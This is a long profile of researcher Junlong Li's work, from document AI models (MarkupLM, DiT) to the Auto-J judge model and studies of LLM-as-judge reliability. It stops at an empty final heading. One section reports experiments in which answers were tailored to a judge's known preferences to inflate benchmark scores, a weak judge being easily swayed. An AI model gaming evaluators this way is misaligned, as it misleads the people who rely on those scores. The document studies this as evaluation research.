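# Junlong Li: research career from document AI to the evaluation of language models

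## Who is Junlong Li, and where has Li studied and worked?

Junlong Li is a computer scientist who works on large language models, particularly on how to judge the quality of their answers. Li earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) and began a PhD at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in September 2025. Between 2021 and 2025, Li co-wrote at least sixteen papers and was first author of eight of them, sometimes jointly.

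Two of the eight are why the work matters to the evaluation of language models. In 2023 Li and co-authors released Auto-J, a language model that compares, criticises and scores the answers of other models. Toolathlon followed in 2025. It is a set of tasks for agents, which are language models that work through a job in many steps by calling software tools, and a program checks the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Tool Decathlon* that fixed rules give a "far more reliable and reproducible evaluation framework" for such work than using a model as the judge. Li has therefore helped to build both kinds of evaluation, each of which can measure things that the other cannot.

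### The terms the papers use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text and can then write answers to prompts. Developers usually train one in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of general data. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want. To make Auto-J, Li and co-authors fine-tuned a finished chat model, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-chat, on roughly 4,400 written judgements. The stages are not always so distinct. In *CodeI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a stage of 3.5 million exercises in predicting the inputs or outputs of code before general fine-tuning on about 1.18 million examples.

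A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, but much harder when the task is to write an email or suggest names for a shop. Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, compare a machine's text with a reference written by a person. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* that no such reference exists for most of what people now ask of a chatbot. People can judge the answers, but that is slow and expensive. A strong commercial model can judge them instead, but the fees add up over large test runs, and nobody can repeat the measurement if the company changes the model behind the service.

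Li's papers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's answers fit what people want from them. In debates about AI safety, the word often has a broader meaning, referring to whether a powerful system's aims are compatible with human interests. The Auto-J paper gives brainstorming and email writing as examples of tasks that revolve around human needs, and its criteria for judging a written plan include clarity, feasibility, creativity and layout. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), which Li did not co-write, uses alignment in much the same sense. It describes the usual test, in which researchers give a model a chosen set of instructions covering many uses, and experts or crowd workers assess the answers. A model can do well on such a test because its answers are accurate, complete and well organised, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model would deceive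 its users or resist correction.

### Shanghai and Microsoft, 2018 to 2022

Li studied computer science in SJTU's IEEE honor class from September 2018 to June 2022. Li's first research was on dialogue, and Li wrote papers as an undergraduate with Zhuosheng Zhang, a natural language processing researcher, and Hai Zhao, who later supervised Li's master's degree. Their 2021 paper was on reading comprehension in multi-turn conversations. Li was first author of a second paper, *Dialogue-adaptive language model pre-training from quality estimation* (2022). A biography from that period on the *Junlong Li* page of Underline, which hosts conference presentations, lists Li's interests as natural language processing, dialogue systems and machine reading comprehension. It does not list evaluation, although the 2022 paper's title refers to quality estimation, which is a scoring problem.

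While still an undergraduate, Li became a research intern in the Natural Language Computing group at Microsoft Research Asia, where Lei Cui guided the work. Cui submitted the first version of MarkupLM, a model for web pages that learns from their markup as well as their words, in October 2021. DiT, a model for images of document pages, followed on 4 March 2022, and a footnote in the paper attributes the contributions to an internship. Li was therefore working with the group by autumn 2021, though the exact start and end dates of the internship are unclear. Microsoft gave Li its Stars of Tomorrow award for interns in 2022.

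Both models belong to document AI, which deals with forms, web pages, tables and scans, where layout carries meaning along with the words. Yiheng Xu shared first authorship of MarkupLM with Li and was second author on DiT. Furu Wei was the last author on both. Tengchao Lv, Cui and Cha Zhang were the other co-authors on *DiT* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022). None of the Microsoft co-authors appears on the later papers about judging answers, where almost all of Li's collaborators were new.

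### The master's degree and GAIR, 2022 to 2025

Li stayed at SJTU for a master's degree under Hai Zhao from September 2022 to March 2025. Li's work closest to Zhao's group in this period was on question answering. Li wrote *Self-Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Open-Domain QA* (2024) as first author, with Jinyuan Wang, Zhang and Zhao. They studied how a language model can answer factual questions on any topic without a training set made for the purpose. Wang led a companion paper on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

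Li turned to evaluation through a research collaboration with Pengfei Liu at the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR). They worked closely together from May 2023 to February 2024, mainly on the evaluation and alignment of language models, while Li was studying for the degree. Zhao remained Li's formal supervisor and also co-authored Auto-J.

GAIR is the group around Liu. The Auto-J paper lists Liu under three affiliations, SJTU, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and GAIR. It gives GAIR as a second affiliation for Li, Shichao Sun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Run-Ze Fan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Weizhe Yuan is listed only under New York University. This suggests that the lab drew its people from several institutions rather than from a single university department.

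Li's papers there deal mostly with what happens to a model after pre-training. Abel (2023) was a project on mathematics. Another project extended the length of text a model can take in, using only 100 training samples. *The Critique of Critique* (2024), led by Sun with Li as second author and Yuan as third, examined how to evaluate a written critique, meaning an explanation of an answer's strengths and faults. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), by Fan, Li and six others, concerned the form of the answers that a model learns from in fine-tuning. Performance on mathematics problems improved, and the team guessed that the reason might be a clearer format, fuller explanations or greater length. They then ran further tests with step-by-step explanations but without the complete format.

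The same paper shows how closely these projects relied on one another. It describes Auto-J as the best critique model apart from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and cites Sun's work for the ranking. Sun, Li and Yuan had all helped build Auto-J. The ranking may still be right, but it is a lab's opinion of its own model, and readers have reason to want an outside comparison before relying on it.

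The timing fits the dates of the stay. The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), dates the release of the preprint and the model to October 2023 and that of a smaller version for Chinese and English to December. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the paper in January 2024.

Li also worked with Fan Zhou on *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), a study of what people and models favour in an answer. Li was first author and Zhou second. Li's connection to Liu's lab continued after February 2024. In September of that year, Li was fourth of five authors on *Programming Every Example*, a paper with Zhou, Liu and others about raising the quality of pre-training data.

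### DeepSeek and Hong Kong

Li also interned at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, before finishing the master's degree. The best evidence is the CodeI/O paper of February 2025, which lists DeepSeek, SJTU and HKUST as Li's affiliations. According to a footnote, Li did the work during an internship at DeepSeek. Four of the six authors, Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Runxin Xu and Yu Wu, gave DeepSeek as their only affiliation.

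LLMpeople, a public directory of AI researchers, places Junlong Li's internship in DeepSeek's LLM Alignment Team. Wu leads that team, which is consistent with Wu's name on the paper but does not establish who guided Li from day to day. Wu had moved to DeepSeek in September 2023 from the same Microsoft group where Li had been an intern. The team works on writing, question answering, search, reasoning, agents and safety, a much wider range than "alignment" covers in the GAIR papers. The directory wrongly lists Li as an MPhil student at HKUST. Li is enrolled for a PhD and won a place in the Hong Kong PhD Fellowship Scheme in 2025.

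A Junlong Li also appears in the long list of contributors to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by rewarding it for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The name is common, but this seems to be the same person. The *Junlong Li* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, includes the R1 report among the account's papers. The same account hosts two versions of MarkupLM and belongs to the GAIR and HKUST research groups. The list of R1 contributors is alphabetical and doesn't show what Li worked on. Li's link to the report on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, depends on the LLMpeople entry.

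Li began working with Junxian He, the PhD supervisor at HKUST, before starting the PhD. In December 2024 Junxian He's group posted a paper on training models to improve their own reasoning about images and text, with Wei Liu and Li as joint first authors. Junxian He was then the last author of CodeI/O. Li started the PhD in September 2025 and expects to finish in June 2028. Toolathlon appeared in October 2025, with Li listed first among five equal contributors and Junxian He as last author. Its other authors include Fan Zhou, who by then also listed HKUST as an affiliation, and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Duke University and the company All Hands AI. ICLR published the paper in 2026.

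| Stage | Dates | Host | Supervisor or mentor | Main paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | Sept 2018 – June 2022 | SJTU | Zhuosheng Zhang (collaborator) | Dialogue pre-training (2022) |
| Internship | About 2021–22 | Microsoft Research Asia | Lei Cui | MarkupLM and DiT (2022) |
| Master's degree | Sept 2022 – March 2025 | SJTU | Hai Zhao (supervisor) | Self-Prompting (2024) |
| Research collaboration | May 2023 – Feb 2024 | GAIR | Pengfei Liu | Auto-J (2023) |
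| Internship | Before Feb 2025 | DeepSeek | Probably Yu Wu's team | CodeI/O (2025) |
| PhD | From Sept 2025 | HKUST | Junxian He (supervisor) | Toolathlon (2025) |

Li's recorded appearances are academic. Underline lists four conference presentations under Li's name, each on a paper Li co-wrote: MarkupLM, Self-Prompting, the study of preferences and *The Critique of Critique*. In October 2023, the same month GAIR released Auto-J, Li gave an invited talk at a workshop on document intelligence, Li's earlier research subject. Li's public positions are those in the papers.

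## What did Li work on before evaluating language models?

Before evaluating language models, Li worked on MarkupLM, a model for web pages, and DiT, a model for scanned pages. From 2019, the Microsoft group that Li later joined built a series of models called LayoutLM, which took in each word together with its position on the page. Position matters because a number on an invoice, for example, makes sense because of the label beside it or the column heading above it. *Read, Parse, Describe* (2026) credits the first two LayoutLM models with making this kind of training central to the field. The approach suited web pages badly because a web page has no fixed positions until a browser draws it, and the same page looks different on a phone and a desktop screen. Scanned pages have fixed positions, but researchers had no large labelled collection for training an image model on them.

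### MarkupLM and the structure of web pages

The source code of a web page consists of text inside nested tags, which form a tree. In *MarkupLM*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a word's place in this tree instead of its place on the screen. The tree is already in the source code, so the model doesn't need a browser to draw the page first.

A standard notation called XPath gives the place as a route down from the top of the tree. Take the path /html/body/div/li[1]/div/span[2]. The text at the end of it sits in the second "span" tag of a "div", which lies inside the first list item ("li") of another "div", and so on up to the whole page. MarkupLM turns the path into one pair for each level, made up of a tag and a number, with 0 where the path gives no number:

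(html, 0), (body, 0), (div, 0), (li, 1), (div, 0), (span, 2)

This path has six levels. Paths vary in length, so the model pads them all to 50 levels, here with 44 blank pairs. At each level it looks up 32 values for the tag and 32 for the number, and adds the two sets together. It joins the 50 results end to end to get 1,600 values, which a small network projects to the model's own width (768 in the smaller version). The model combines the result with its other inputs for each word. *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* (2025), a survey of language models that work with data, lists these as the word itself, its position in the text and the segment it belongs to.

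Two neighbouring entries in a list have paths that differ by one number, so the model receives similar signals for them. But the path doesn't include size, colour or distance on the screen, and a designer can place neighbouring tags at opposite ends of a page.

Li and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a model of English text, and trained it further on 24 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The training used three tasks, none of which needed human labels. In the first, the model fills in missing words using the surrounding words and the paths, which stay visible. In the second, it names the relation between pairs of tags, such as parent and child or siblings. In the third, it predicts whether a title and a page belong together.

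The team tested MarkupLM on WebSRC, a set of questions about web pages, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. The smaller MarkupLM scored 68.39%, against 62.77% for H-PLM, a method that feeds the tags to an ordinary text model as if they were extra words. The larger one scored 74.43% without using images of the pages, slightly above the 73.22% for V-PLM, which does use them.

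A smaller trial run isolated the effect of the training tasks. Training only on filling in missing words gave a score of 54.29%, and training on all three tasks gave 59.56%. The full model of the same size scored almost nine points higher still, which suggests that the larger training run mattered at least as much as the choice of tasks.

Results were more mixed on SWDE, which tests how well a system extracts facts, such as a film's director, from websites it has not trained on. Systems are scored by F1, which accounts for both wrong and missed extractions. With a single website to learn from, MarkupLM's pre-training did not quite make up for the specialised design of SimpDOM, a system built for this kind of extraction. The smaller MarkupLM scored 82.11 and SimpDOM 83.06. With more sites to learn from, the smaller MarkupLM scored higher than SimpDOM.

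MarkupLM also takes in text only from the ends of the tree's branches, and it can only select those pieces. If a shop puts the currency sign, pounds and pence of a price in separate tags, the model can't select the whole price as one piece. *Markup Language Modeling for Web Document Understanding* (2025) presents a variant, MarkupLM++, that inserts the tags into the text as extra tokens, so the model can select the tag that encloses the whole price.

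### DiT and the look of a scanned page

Li and colleagues trained DiT, short for Document Image Transformer, on unlabelled pages because documents had no equivalent of ImageNet, a large collection of human-labelled images used to train models for photographs. Researchers had labelled some large document collections automatically, but these came mostly from academic papers, which resemble one another and look little like receipts or forms. Li's team adapted its training method from BEiT, a model for photographs that learns by predicting the missing parts of an image.

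The training program shrinks each page to 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and hides blocks of patches covering 40% of the page. A full page of print is illegible at this size, so DiT learns how a page looks rather than its wording.

DiT predicts which codebook entry matches each hidden patch of the image, rather than redrawing the missing pixels, much as a text model predicts a missing word. The codebook has 8,192 entries and works as a vocabulary of small visual patterns. A separate network, the tokenizer, first matches every patch to one of these entries.

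The quality of the codebook limits what the model can learn. BEiT used the tokenizer of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which was trained on 400 million general images. When Li and colleagues encoded document pages with it and rebuilt them from the codes, the borders of lines and letters came out blurred, so a model couldn't learn much about text from those codes. They trained a new tokenizer on 42 million page images from the IIT-CDIP collection, and its reconstructions had sharper edges. They then trained DiT on the same images for 500,000 steps of 2,048 pages each, or roughly 24 passes through the collection.

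The team fine-tuned DiT for four tasks. They also reran several general image models about the size of the smaller DiT, which has 87 million parameters (the adjustable values in a network). The larger DiT has 304 million. All scores in the table are out of 100, and the larger DiT produced the best DiT result in every row.

| Task and test set | Earlier system | Best general image model of similar size | Smaller DiT | Best DiT result |
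|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by type (RVL-CDIP) | 91.11 single model; 92.77 ensemble | 91.42 | 92.11 | 92.69 |
| Finding parts of the layout (PubLayNet) | 91.0 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Finding tables (ICDAR 2019 cTDaR) | 94.23 | 95.03 | 95.30 | 96.55 |
| Finding text (FUNSD) | 85.78 | 93.81 | 93.88 | 94.29 |

DiT's largest gain was in sorting pages into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and memos. The larger version scored within a tenth of a point of an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several models. But the pages came from RVL-CDIP, a dataset drawn from the same IIT-CDIP collection that DiT trained on. The test pages were therefore similar to its training pages, and DiT may have seen some of them without their labels.

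Factors other than document pre-training contributed a good deal to the best results in the other three rows. Between models of similar size, the gain was about 0.3 points for layout and tables and less than 0.1 for text. The top layout and table scores also depend on Cascade R-CNN, a stronger method for drawing boxes around objects. It raised the layout score of ResNeXt, an older type of image network, from 92.0 to 93.5, the same score the smaller DiT got with the simpler method. The top text score came after extra training on a million synthetic documents. On text, both DiT and ResNeXt (93.07) scored far higher than a commercial text-recognition engine (85.04).

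BEiT scored slightly higher than the smaller DiT on tables in archival documents, with 96.35 against 96.24. The team attributed this to DiT's tokenizer, which had learned from grey images, while many historical pages have colour.

### Document AI since 2022

Many recent systems convert a whole page into structured text, a task known as document parsing. Some are pipelines, in which one model finds the regions of a page, another reads them and a last step merges the results. Others use a single model that converts the page to text in one pass. According to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), pipelines held the top three places on a leading benchmark, OmniDocBench v1.6, in July 2026. OvisOCR2 is an attempt to outperform them with a single model of 0.8 billion parameters, adapted from the general-purpose Qwen3.5.

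*Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) explains that general models that take both images and text can now interpret a page's layout and wording without separate text recognition. It also reports that some large models built for documents confuse the reading order or invent text when pages are long or complex. There is therefore still a practical reason to use the approach behind DiT, in which a vision model finds things on the page and other software reads them.

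Researchers also still use DiT itself. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) treats it as a strong candidate for sorting pages because it was trained on documents, and compares it with ViT, a model of the same basic design trained on ImageNet. ViT was among the most accurate image models in that study, so a model can evidently sort pages well without pre-training on documents.

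The later survey *LLM/Agent-as-Data-Analyst* criticises pre-trained models that build in the tag tree, as MarkupLM does, for their short context windows, high training costs and limited ability to generalise.

### Dialogue and question answering with Hai Zhao

Li's papers with Hai Zhao at SJTU had little to do with layout. The 2022 paper on dialogue, in the journal *Neurocomputing*, starts from the observation that ordinary training text does not teach a model what makes a good reply. Li and co-authors chose three qualities to train for: coherence, specificity and informativeness. "I don't know", for example, is a coherent reply to almost any question but is neither specific nor informative.

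To teach coherence, they damaged conversations by reordering, inserting or replacing remarks, and trained the model to tell coherent conversations from damaged ones. The rest of the training signal came from an automatic score for specificity and informativeness. Auto-J also deals with the quality of replies, but its judgements are the model's output, not a means of training it. The shared subject doesn't show that one project led to the other.

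In *Self-Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Open-Domain QA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked on answering factual questions on any topic. The usual systems search a large store of documents and take the answer from the best matches, which requires both the store and many training questions. Self-Prompting requires neither. It has a language model write its own practice questions, then puts some of them before each real question as examples.

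The model lists examples of a topic, such as video games, and writes a short Wikipedia-style passage about each. It picks out names and dates from the passage and writes a question that each one answers. The model then answers the question from the passage, and the program discards the pair if the two answers differ. The model also adds a one-sentence explanation. This produced 4,883 questions from 977 passages. When a real question arrives, the program sorts the pool into ten clusters by meaning and takes the example closest to the question from each, so that the examples are relevant but varied.

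The method raised the average exact match of a version of GPT-3 from 30.7% to 46.2% on three sets of test questions. RAG, a system that uses a document store and was trained for the task, scored 48.6%. On a sample of the questions, GPT-3 scored 48.2% when the examples gave the explanation after the answer and 43.3% when they gave it first. Prompts meant to make models reason usually put the explanation first.

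The number of generated questions mattered much less. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained for code, scored 51.8% with 100 questions and 52.6% with the full pool. The examples therefore seem mainly to show the model what kind of answer the task calls for, and the knowledge must already be in the model. The claim to use no training data needs qualifying, because the team based its list of topics on the answers in TriviaQA, one of the three test sets.

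Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge the answers as well, and the gains were smaller. GPT-3 improved by 14.2 points on exact match and by 8.1 when GPT-4 was the judge. For GPT-NeoX, a smaller open model, the gains were 15.1 and 3.2 points. Much of the improvement in exact match probably came from wording closer to the reference rather than from more correct answers.

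The first version of the paper appeared in December 2022, but the version of GPT-4 that judged the answers dates from November 2023, a month after the release of Auto-J, so this was not Li's first step towards model judges.

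## How did Li and the GAIR lab try to measure whether a model's answers are good?

Li and the GAIR lab trained Auto-J to judge other models' answers, then studied which features of an answer make people and models choose it. In 2023, the usual graders for an email or a travel plan were humans, who were slow, and commercial models such as GPT-4, which were costly. Smaller open judges each did only one job. PandaLM compared two answers and gave a brief explanation, while Shepherd criticised one answer at a time. Li and colleagues wanted an open model that could do both and explain its verdicts in detail.

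### Building Auto-J

The team sorted requests to chatbots into 58 scenarios, from planning a trip to translating code, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. Some criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, apply to many scenarios, while others apply to only one. The team then gathered public datasets in which people had chosen between two answers to the same prompt, and trained a classifier to assign each prompt to a scenario. The classifier was right on about 73% of its test prompts, so some answers must have been judged by the wrong criteria.

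For pairwise comparisons, the team gave GPT-4 a prompt, two answers and the criteria for the scenario, and GPT-4 wrote a comparison that gave its reasons and ended in a verdict. The team kept the comparison only if the verdict matched the existing human choice. This left 3,436 examples, with no more than 100 from any scenario. The filter removed every case in which GPT-4 and people disagreed, and a judge might have learned a good deal about human preferences from those cases.

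The 960 single-response examples had no human labels to check them against. GPT-4 wrote one critique of each answer with the criteria and one without, then merged them and gave the answer a score from 1 to 10. One answer was a five-day itinerary for France that stopped after day four. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The one written without the criteria also mentioned how far the Riviera is from Paris, and the one written with them mentioned the lack of a budget. GPT-4 included all three points in the merged critique and gave the answer a score of 5.

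The team left the criteria out of Auto-J's training prompts because early versions given the criteria often just paraphrased them. Instead, the model learned them from GPT-4's judgements. To reduce positional bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, the team added a copy of every comparison with the two answers swapped. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-chat on the whole set for five passes.

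### Agreement with people

The main test used 1,392 pairs of answers, 24 from each scenario, with a human label for the better answer or a tie. Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders. A verdict counted as correct only if it stayed the same and matched the human label. A judge guessing at random among the three options would score about 11%.

| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Same verdict after the swap (%) | Agreement among unchanged verdicts (%) |
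|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 73 |
| Auto-J | 55.0 | 83.4 | 66 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 46.1 | 69.9 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 42.7 | 62.4 | 68 |
| Claude 2 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 67 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 29.8 | 48.6 | 61 |

The last column, which is the first divided by the second, shows how often each model agreed with people when its verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped. The two models were about equal on this measure, although Auto-J scored 12 points higher than ChatGPT overall. Most of Auto-J's lead came from changing its verdict less often. The comparison is a little unfair to Auto-J, since ChatGPT's unchanged verdicts were probably on the easier pairs. Even so, the training seems to have taught the model to ignore the order of the answers more than to recognise a better one.

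Ties may have lowered the score. They made up 27% of the test pairs but only 7% of the training comparisons, and a judge that never called a tie could not have scored above 73%. Auto-J's results also varied by subject. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on general communication (55.2% against 52.4%) but far lower on code (47.5% against 68.3%).

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Auto-J that gave only a verdict, and it agreed with people about as often as the full model. They concluded that writing explanations did not make Auto-J less accurate. The explanations did not make it more accurate either, even though Auto-J writes them before its verdict.

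### GPT-4 as teacher and grader

Auto-J learned from judgements written by GPT-4, which also graded the results in several tests. In one test, the team ranked 53 open models by the average score Auto-J gave their answers to AlpacaEval, a standard set of prompts for chatbots, and compared this ranking with GPT-4's. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between the two judges' scores for individual answers was only 0.57, so much of the disagreement evidently averages out over a whole test set.

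Both figures measure how closely Auto-J matches GPT-4. If GPT-4 is biased toward long or neatly arranged answers, learning the same bias will raise Auto-J's correlation with it. The ranking result is good evidence that Auto-J could replace GPT-4 cheaply on a leaderboard of that period, but it doesn't show that either model ranked the chatbots correctly.

The 1,392 human-labelled pairs do not have this problem, and neither does a human check of the critiques. Four graduate students compared Auto-J's critiques of 232 answers with those of other models, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons. GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critique to ChatGPT's 171 times, while the students did so 117 times. The students often called a tie where GPT-4 picked a winner. Li and colleagues suggest that the clear structure of Auto-J's critiques led GPT-4 to focus less on their content. In this test, GPT-4 exaggerated the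 lead of Auto-J, which was trained on its output, but the students also favoured Auto-J.

The students even preferred Auto-J's critiques to GPT-4's, by 107 to 84 with 41 ties. That lead came entirely from two groups of scenarios, functional writing (such as job applications and recipes) and general communication, where Auto-J won by 62 to 17. In the remaining scenarios it lost by 67 to 45, including 8 to 2 on exam questions.

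*The Critique of Critique* (2024), also from GAIR, uses a more exact measure than reader preference, which can favor a critique that contains mistakes. GPT-4 breaks a critique into its smallest self-contained claims, and the precision score reflects how many are correct. This makes the grading easier to inspect, but GPT-4 still does much of it.

The lab also used written criteria to improve training data. In *Reformatted Alignment*, people described a suitable format for each of 46 kinds of task, and a language model rewrote existing training answers to match that format. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 46.77% to 56.63% after training on the rewritten answers. The test compares the last number in a response with the known solution, so this gain doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. For the more open-ended AlpacaEval, the team used Auto-J as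 one of its graders.

### What people and models prefer

Auto-J learned to predict which answer people would choose. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied the reasons for such choices. They took about 5,200 pairs of answers, along with users' votes, from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two models and vote for the better reply. They then had 32 language models choose between the same answers, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

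They described each answer by 29 properties, such as friendliness, length, admitting limits and supporting the user's opinions. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of these from 0 to 3 and listed any factual, mathematical or coding errors by severity. For each property, the pair then received a difference *d* of +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. (For errors, the answer with fewer gets the +1.) A logistic regression finds the weights *w* that best predict a judge's choices:

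P(A preferred) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₉d₂₉), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A and B are equal on everything, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%. If they differ only in that A has fewer severe errors, people would prefer A with a probability of 62.86%, averaged over the scenarios, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.53. For GPT-4-Turbo, the probability is 76.19% and the weight is about 1.16. If B also had some other advantage worth 0.53 to both judges, the two advantages would cancel out for people, who would choose A 50% of the time, but GPT-4-Turbo would still choose A about 65% of the time.

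Moderate errors mattered much less to people (52.45%), and minor ones made no real difference. People also tended to favour answers that supported their stated opinions. They disliked answers in which the model admitted its limits, especially when the request was unsafe. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences depended more on correctness, clarity and harmlessness, but in creative writing, admitting limits was also among its three least preferred properties.

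The dislike of admitted limits does not necessarily show a dislike of honesty, because the property covers remarks such as "I cannot do something", and an answer that contains one usually leaves the request unfulfilled. The regression treats the properties as separate influences, which the team lists as a limitation, so it may not separate the effect of the admission from the effect of the missing help. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern in related work on the wording of uncertainty, where models marked answers down for expressing doubt and people did not.

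A more serious difficulty is that GPT-4-Turbo both labelled the errors and was one of the judges whose sensitivity to errors the study measured. If it overlooked a mistake while labelling, it would probably overlook it while judging too, so its choices would fit its own labels better than people's choices could. Four of the authors checked 50 samples and agreed with 93.1% of the ratings for basic properties and 85.1% of the errors it had listed. They also found that it had missed no errors in 90% of the answers. Those rates are high enough to trust the broad pattern, but the authors were checking their own method, and the gap between 62.86% and 76.19% is probably somewhat too wide.

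Among the 32 models, those of similar size had similar preferences, whichever company had made them. The average correlation was 0.83 among models below 14 billion parameters, 0.88 among those above 30 billion, and 0.74 between the two groups. Fine-tuning a model for alignment mostly left its preferences as they were but made it express them much more strongly.

### Fitting answers to the judge

Answers can be tailored to a judge whose preferences are known. Li and colleagues instructed four models to write answers with the three properties a particular judge preferred most, or the three it preferred least, and tested them on two popular benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answer beats one from GPT-4-Turbo, and MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10.

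The largest rise was 31.94 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo went from 50% to 81.94% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, as the judge. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, no model gained more than 2.76 points from the instructions, though one lost 27.92 when told to adopt the disliked properties. On MT-Bench, the largest change from instructions was a drop of 0.59 points. Fine-tuning had a larger effect there. It lowered one small model's score by as much as 1.02 points and raised it by as much as 0.74.

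The experiment shows that a weak judge's scores are easy to raise by giving answers the properties it likes. With a strong judge, it mainly shows that a model's scores can be lowered, which is unsurprising and of little use to a company trying to improve its leaderboard ranking. When two of the authors judged answers to 80 of the prompts themselves, the liked properties never raised a model's win rate by more than 3.75 percentage points, or three prompts.

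### Auto-J and model judges since 2023

Auto-J's test pairs came largely from the same datasets as its training pairs, so results on other people's tests matter. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that Auto-J did well on ordinary pairs. It scored 72.2% on the test set built for PandaLM, compared with 69.0% for PandaLM itself and 75.8% for a later version of GPT-4.

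Auto-J did badly on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the wrong answer is more fluent or more detailed than the right one. On the four adversarial sets, it chose correctly for 20.9% to 46.8% of the pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while GPT-4 chose correctly for 64.2% to 76.6%. Huang and colleagues also rewrote Auto-J's prompt to ask about one particular quality, such as factual accuracy, but this hardly changed the results on most of their tests. They argue that fine-tuning had turned the open judges into single-task classifiers that no longer followed new instructions. For Auto-J, this seems to result from leaving the criteria out of the prompt, which means users don't have to supply any but can't easily change them.

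*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, one correct and one subtly wrong, so style offered little clue to which was correct. Auto-J judged 36.57% of the pairs correctly, and its verdict changed on 43.71% when the answers were swapped, compared with 17% on its own test. The consistency it had gained from swapped training examples therefore did not carry over to harder material. GPT-4o scored 56.57%, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 80.86%.

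Newer general-purpose models are now far more accurate than both, so accuracy is no longer a good reason to choose Auto-J. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct label on 96.4% of JudgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%. They scored one verdict per pair, which is more lenient than requiring the same verdict after the two answers swap positions, but GPT-4o got only 66.7% under the same rules.

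The same study found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.2% of MT-Bench's human-labelled pairs, excluding ties, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.9%. Judges had become far better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but they agreed with people only slightly more often. One likely reason is that people disagree with each other, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. Another, which Li and colleagues measured in their work on preferences, is that people often choose an answer for reasons other than its correctness.

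Positional bias has shrunk in many models but has not disappeared. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, GPT-4o changed its verdict on 58.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped, though many of these comparisons were presumably between answers of nearly equal quality. Auto-J's rule of counting only verdicts that stay the same after the swap is still sound practice.

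Estimates of other biases depend on how researchers look for them. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) alters answers to provoke twelve kinds of bias and gives an overall bias score of 35.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues likewise found that the weaker judge was much easier to influence.

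Auto-J's critiques were meant to make its verdicts easier to trust, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) later reported that model judges often decide consistently for reasons they don't acknowledge. A critique is therefore weak evidence of why the model chose its verdict, though it can still help a person find a real fault in an answer, such as the missing fifth day in France.

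## Why did Li turn to reasoning data and tests that a program can check?

Li's papers give technical arguments for this work but no personal reason for the change of subject. CodeI/O argues that models have plenty of training data for mathematics and programming but little for most other kinds of reasoning, and that ordinary computer code could fill the gap. Toolathlon argues that a program can check an agent's work more reliably than a model can judge it. By then Li had helped build Auto-J and shown that a weak judge's scores are easy to raise, but neither paper gives that experience as the motive.

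In the acknowledgements, Li and colleagues also credit an unpublished project with largely inspiring CodeI/O, and name Fan Zhou and Qian Liu among the project's core participants. Both had recently written *Programming Every Example* with Li.

### Turning code into reasoning exercises

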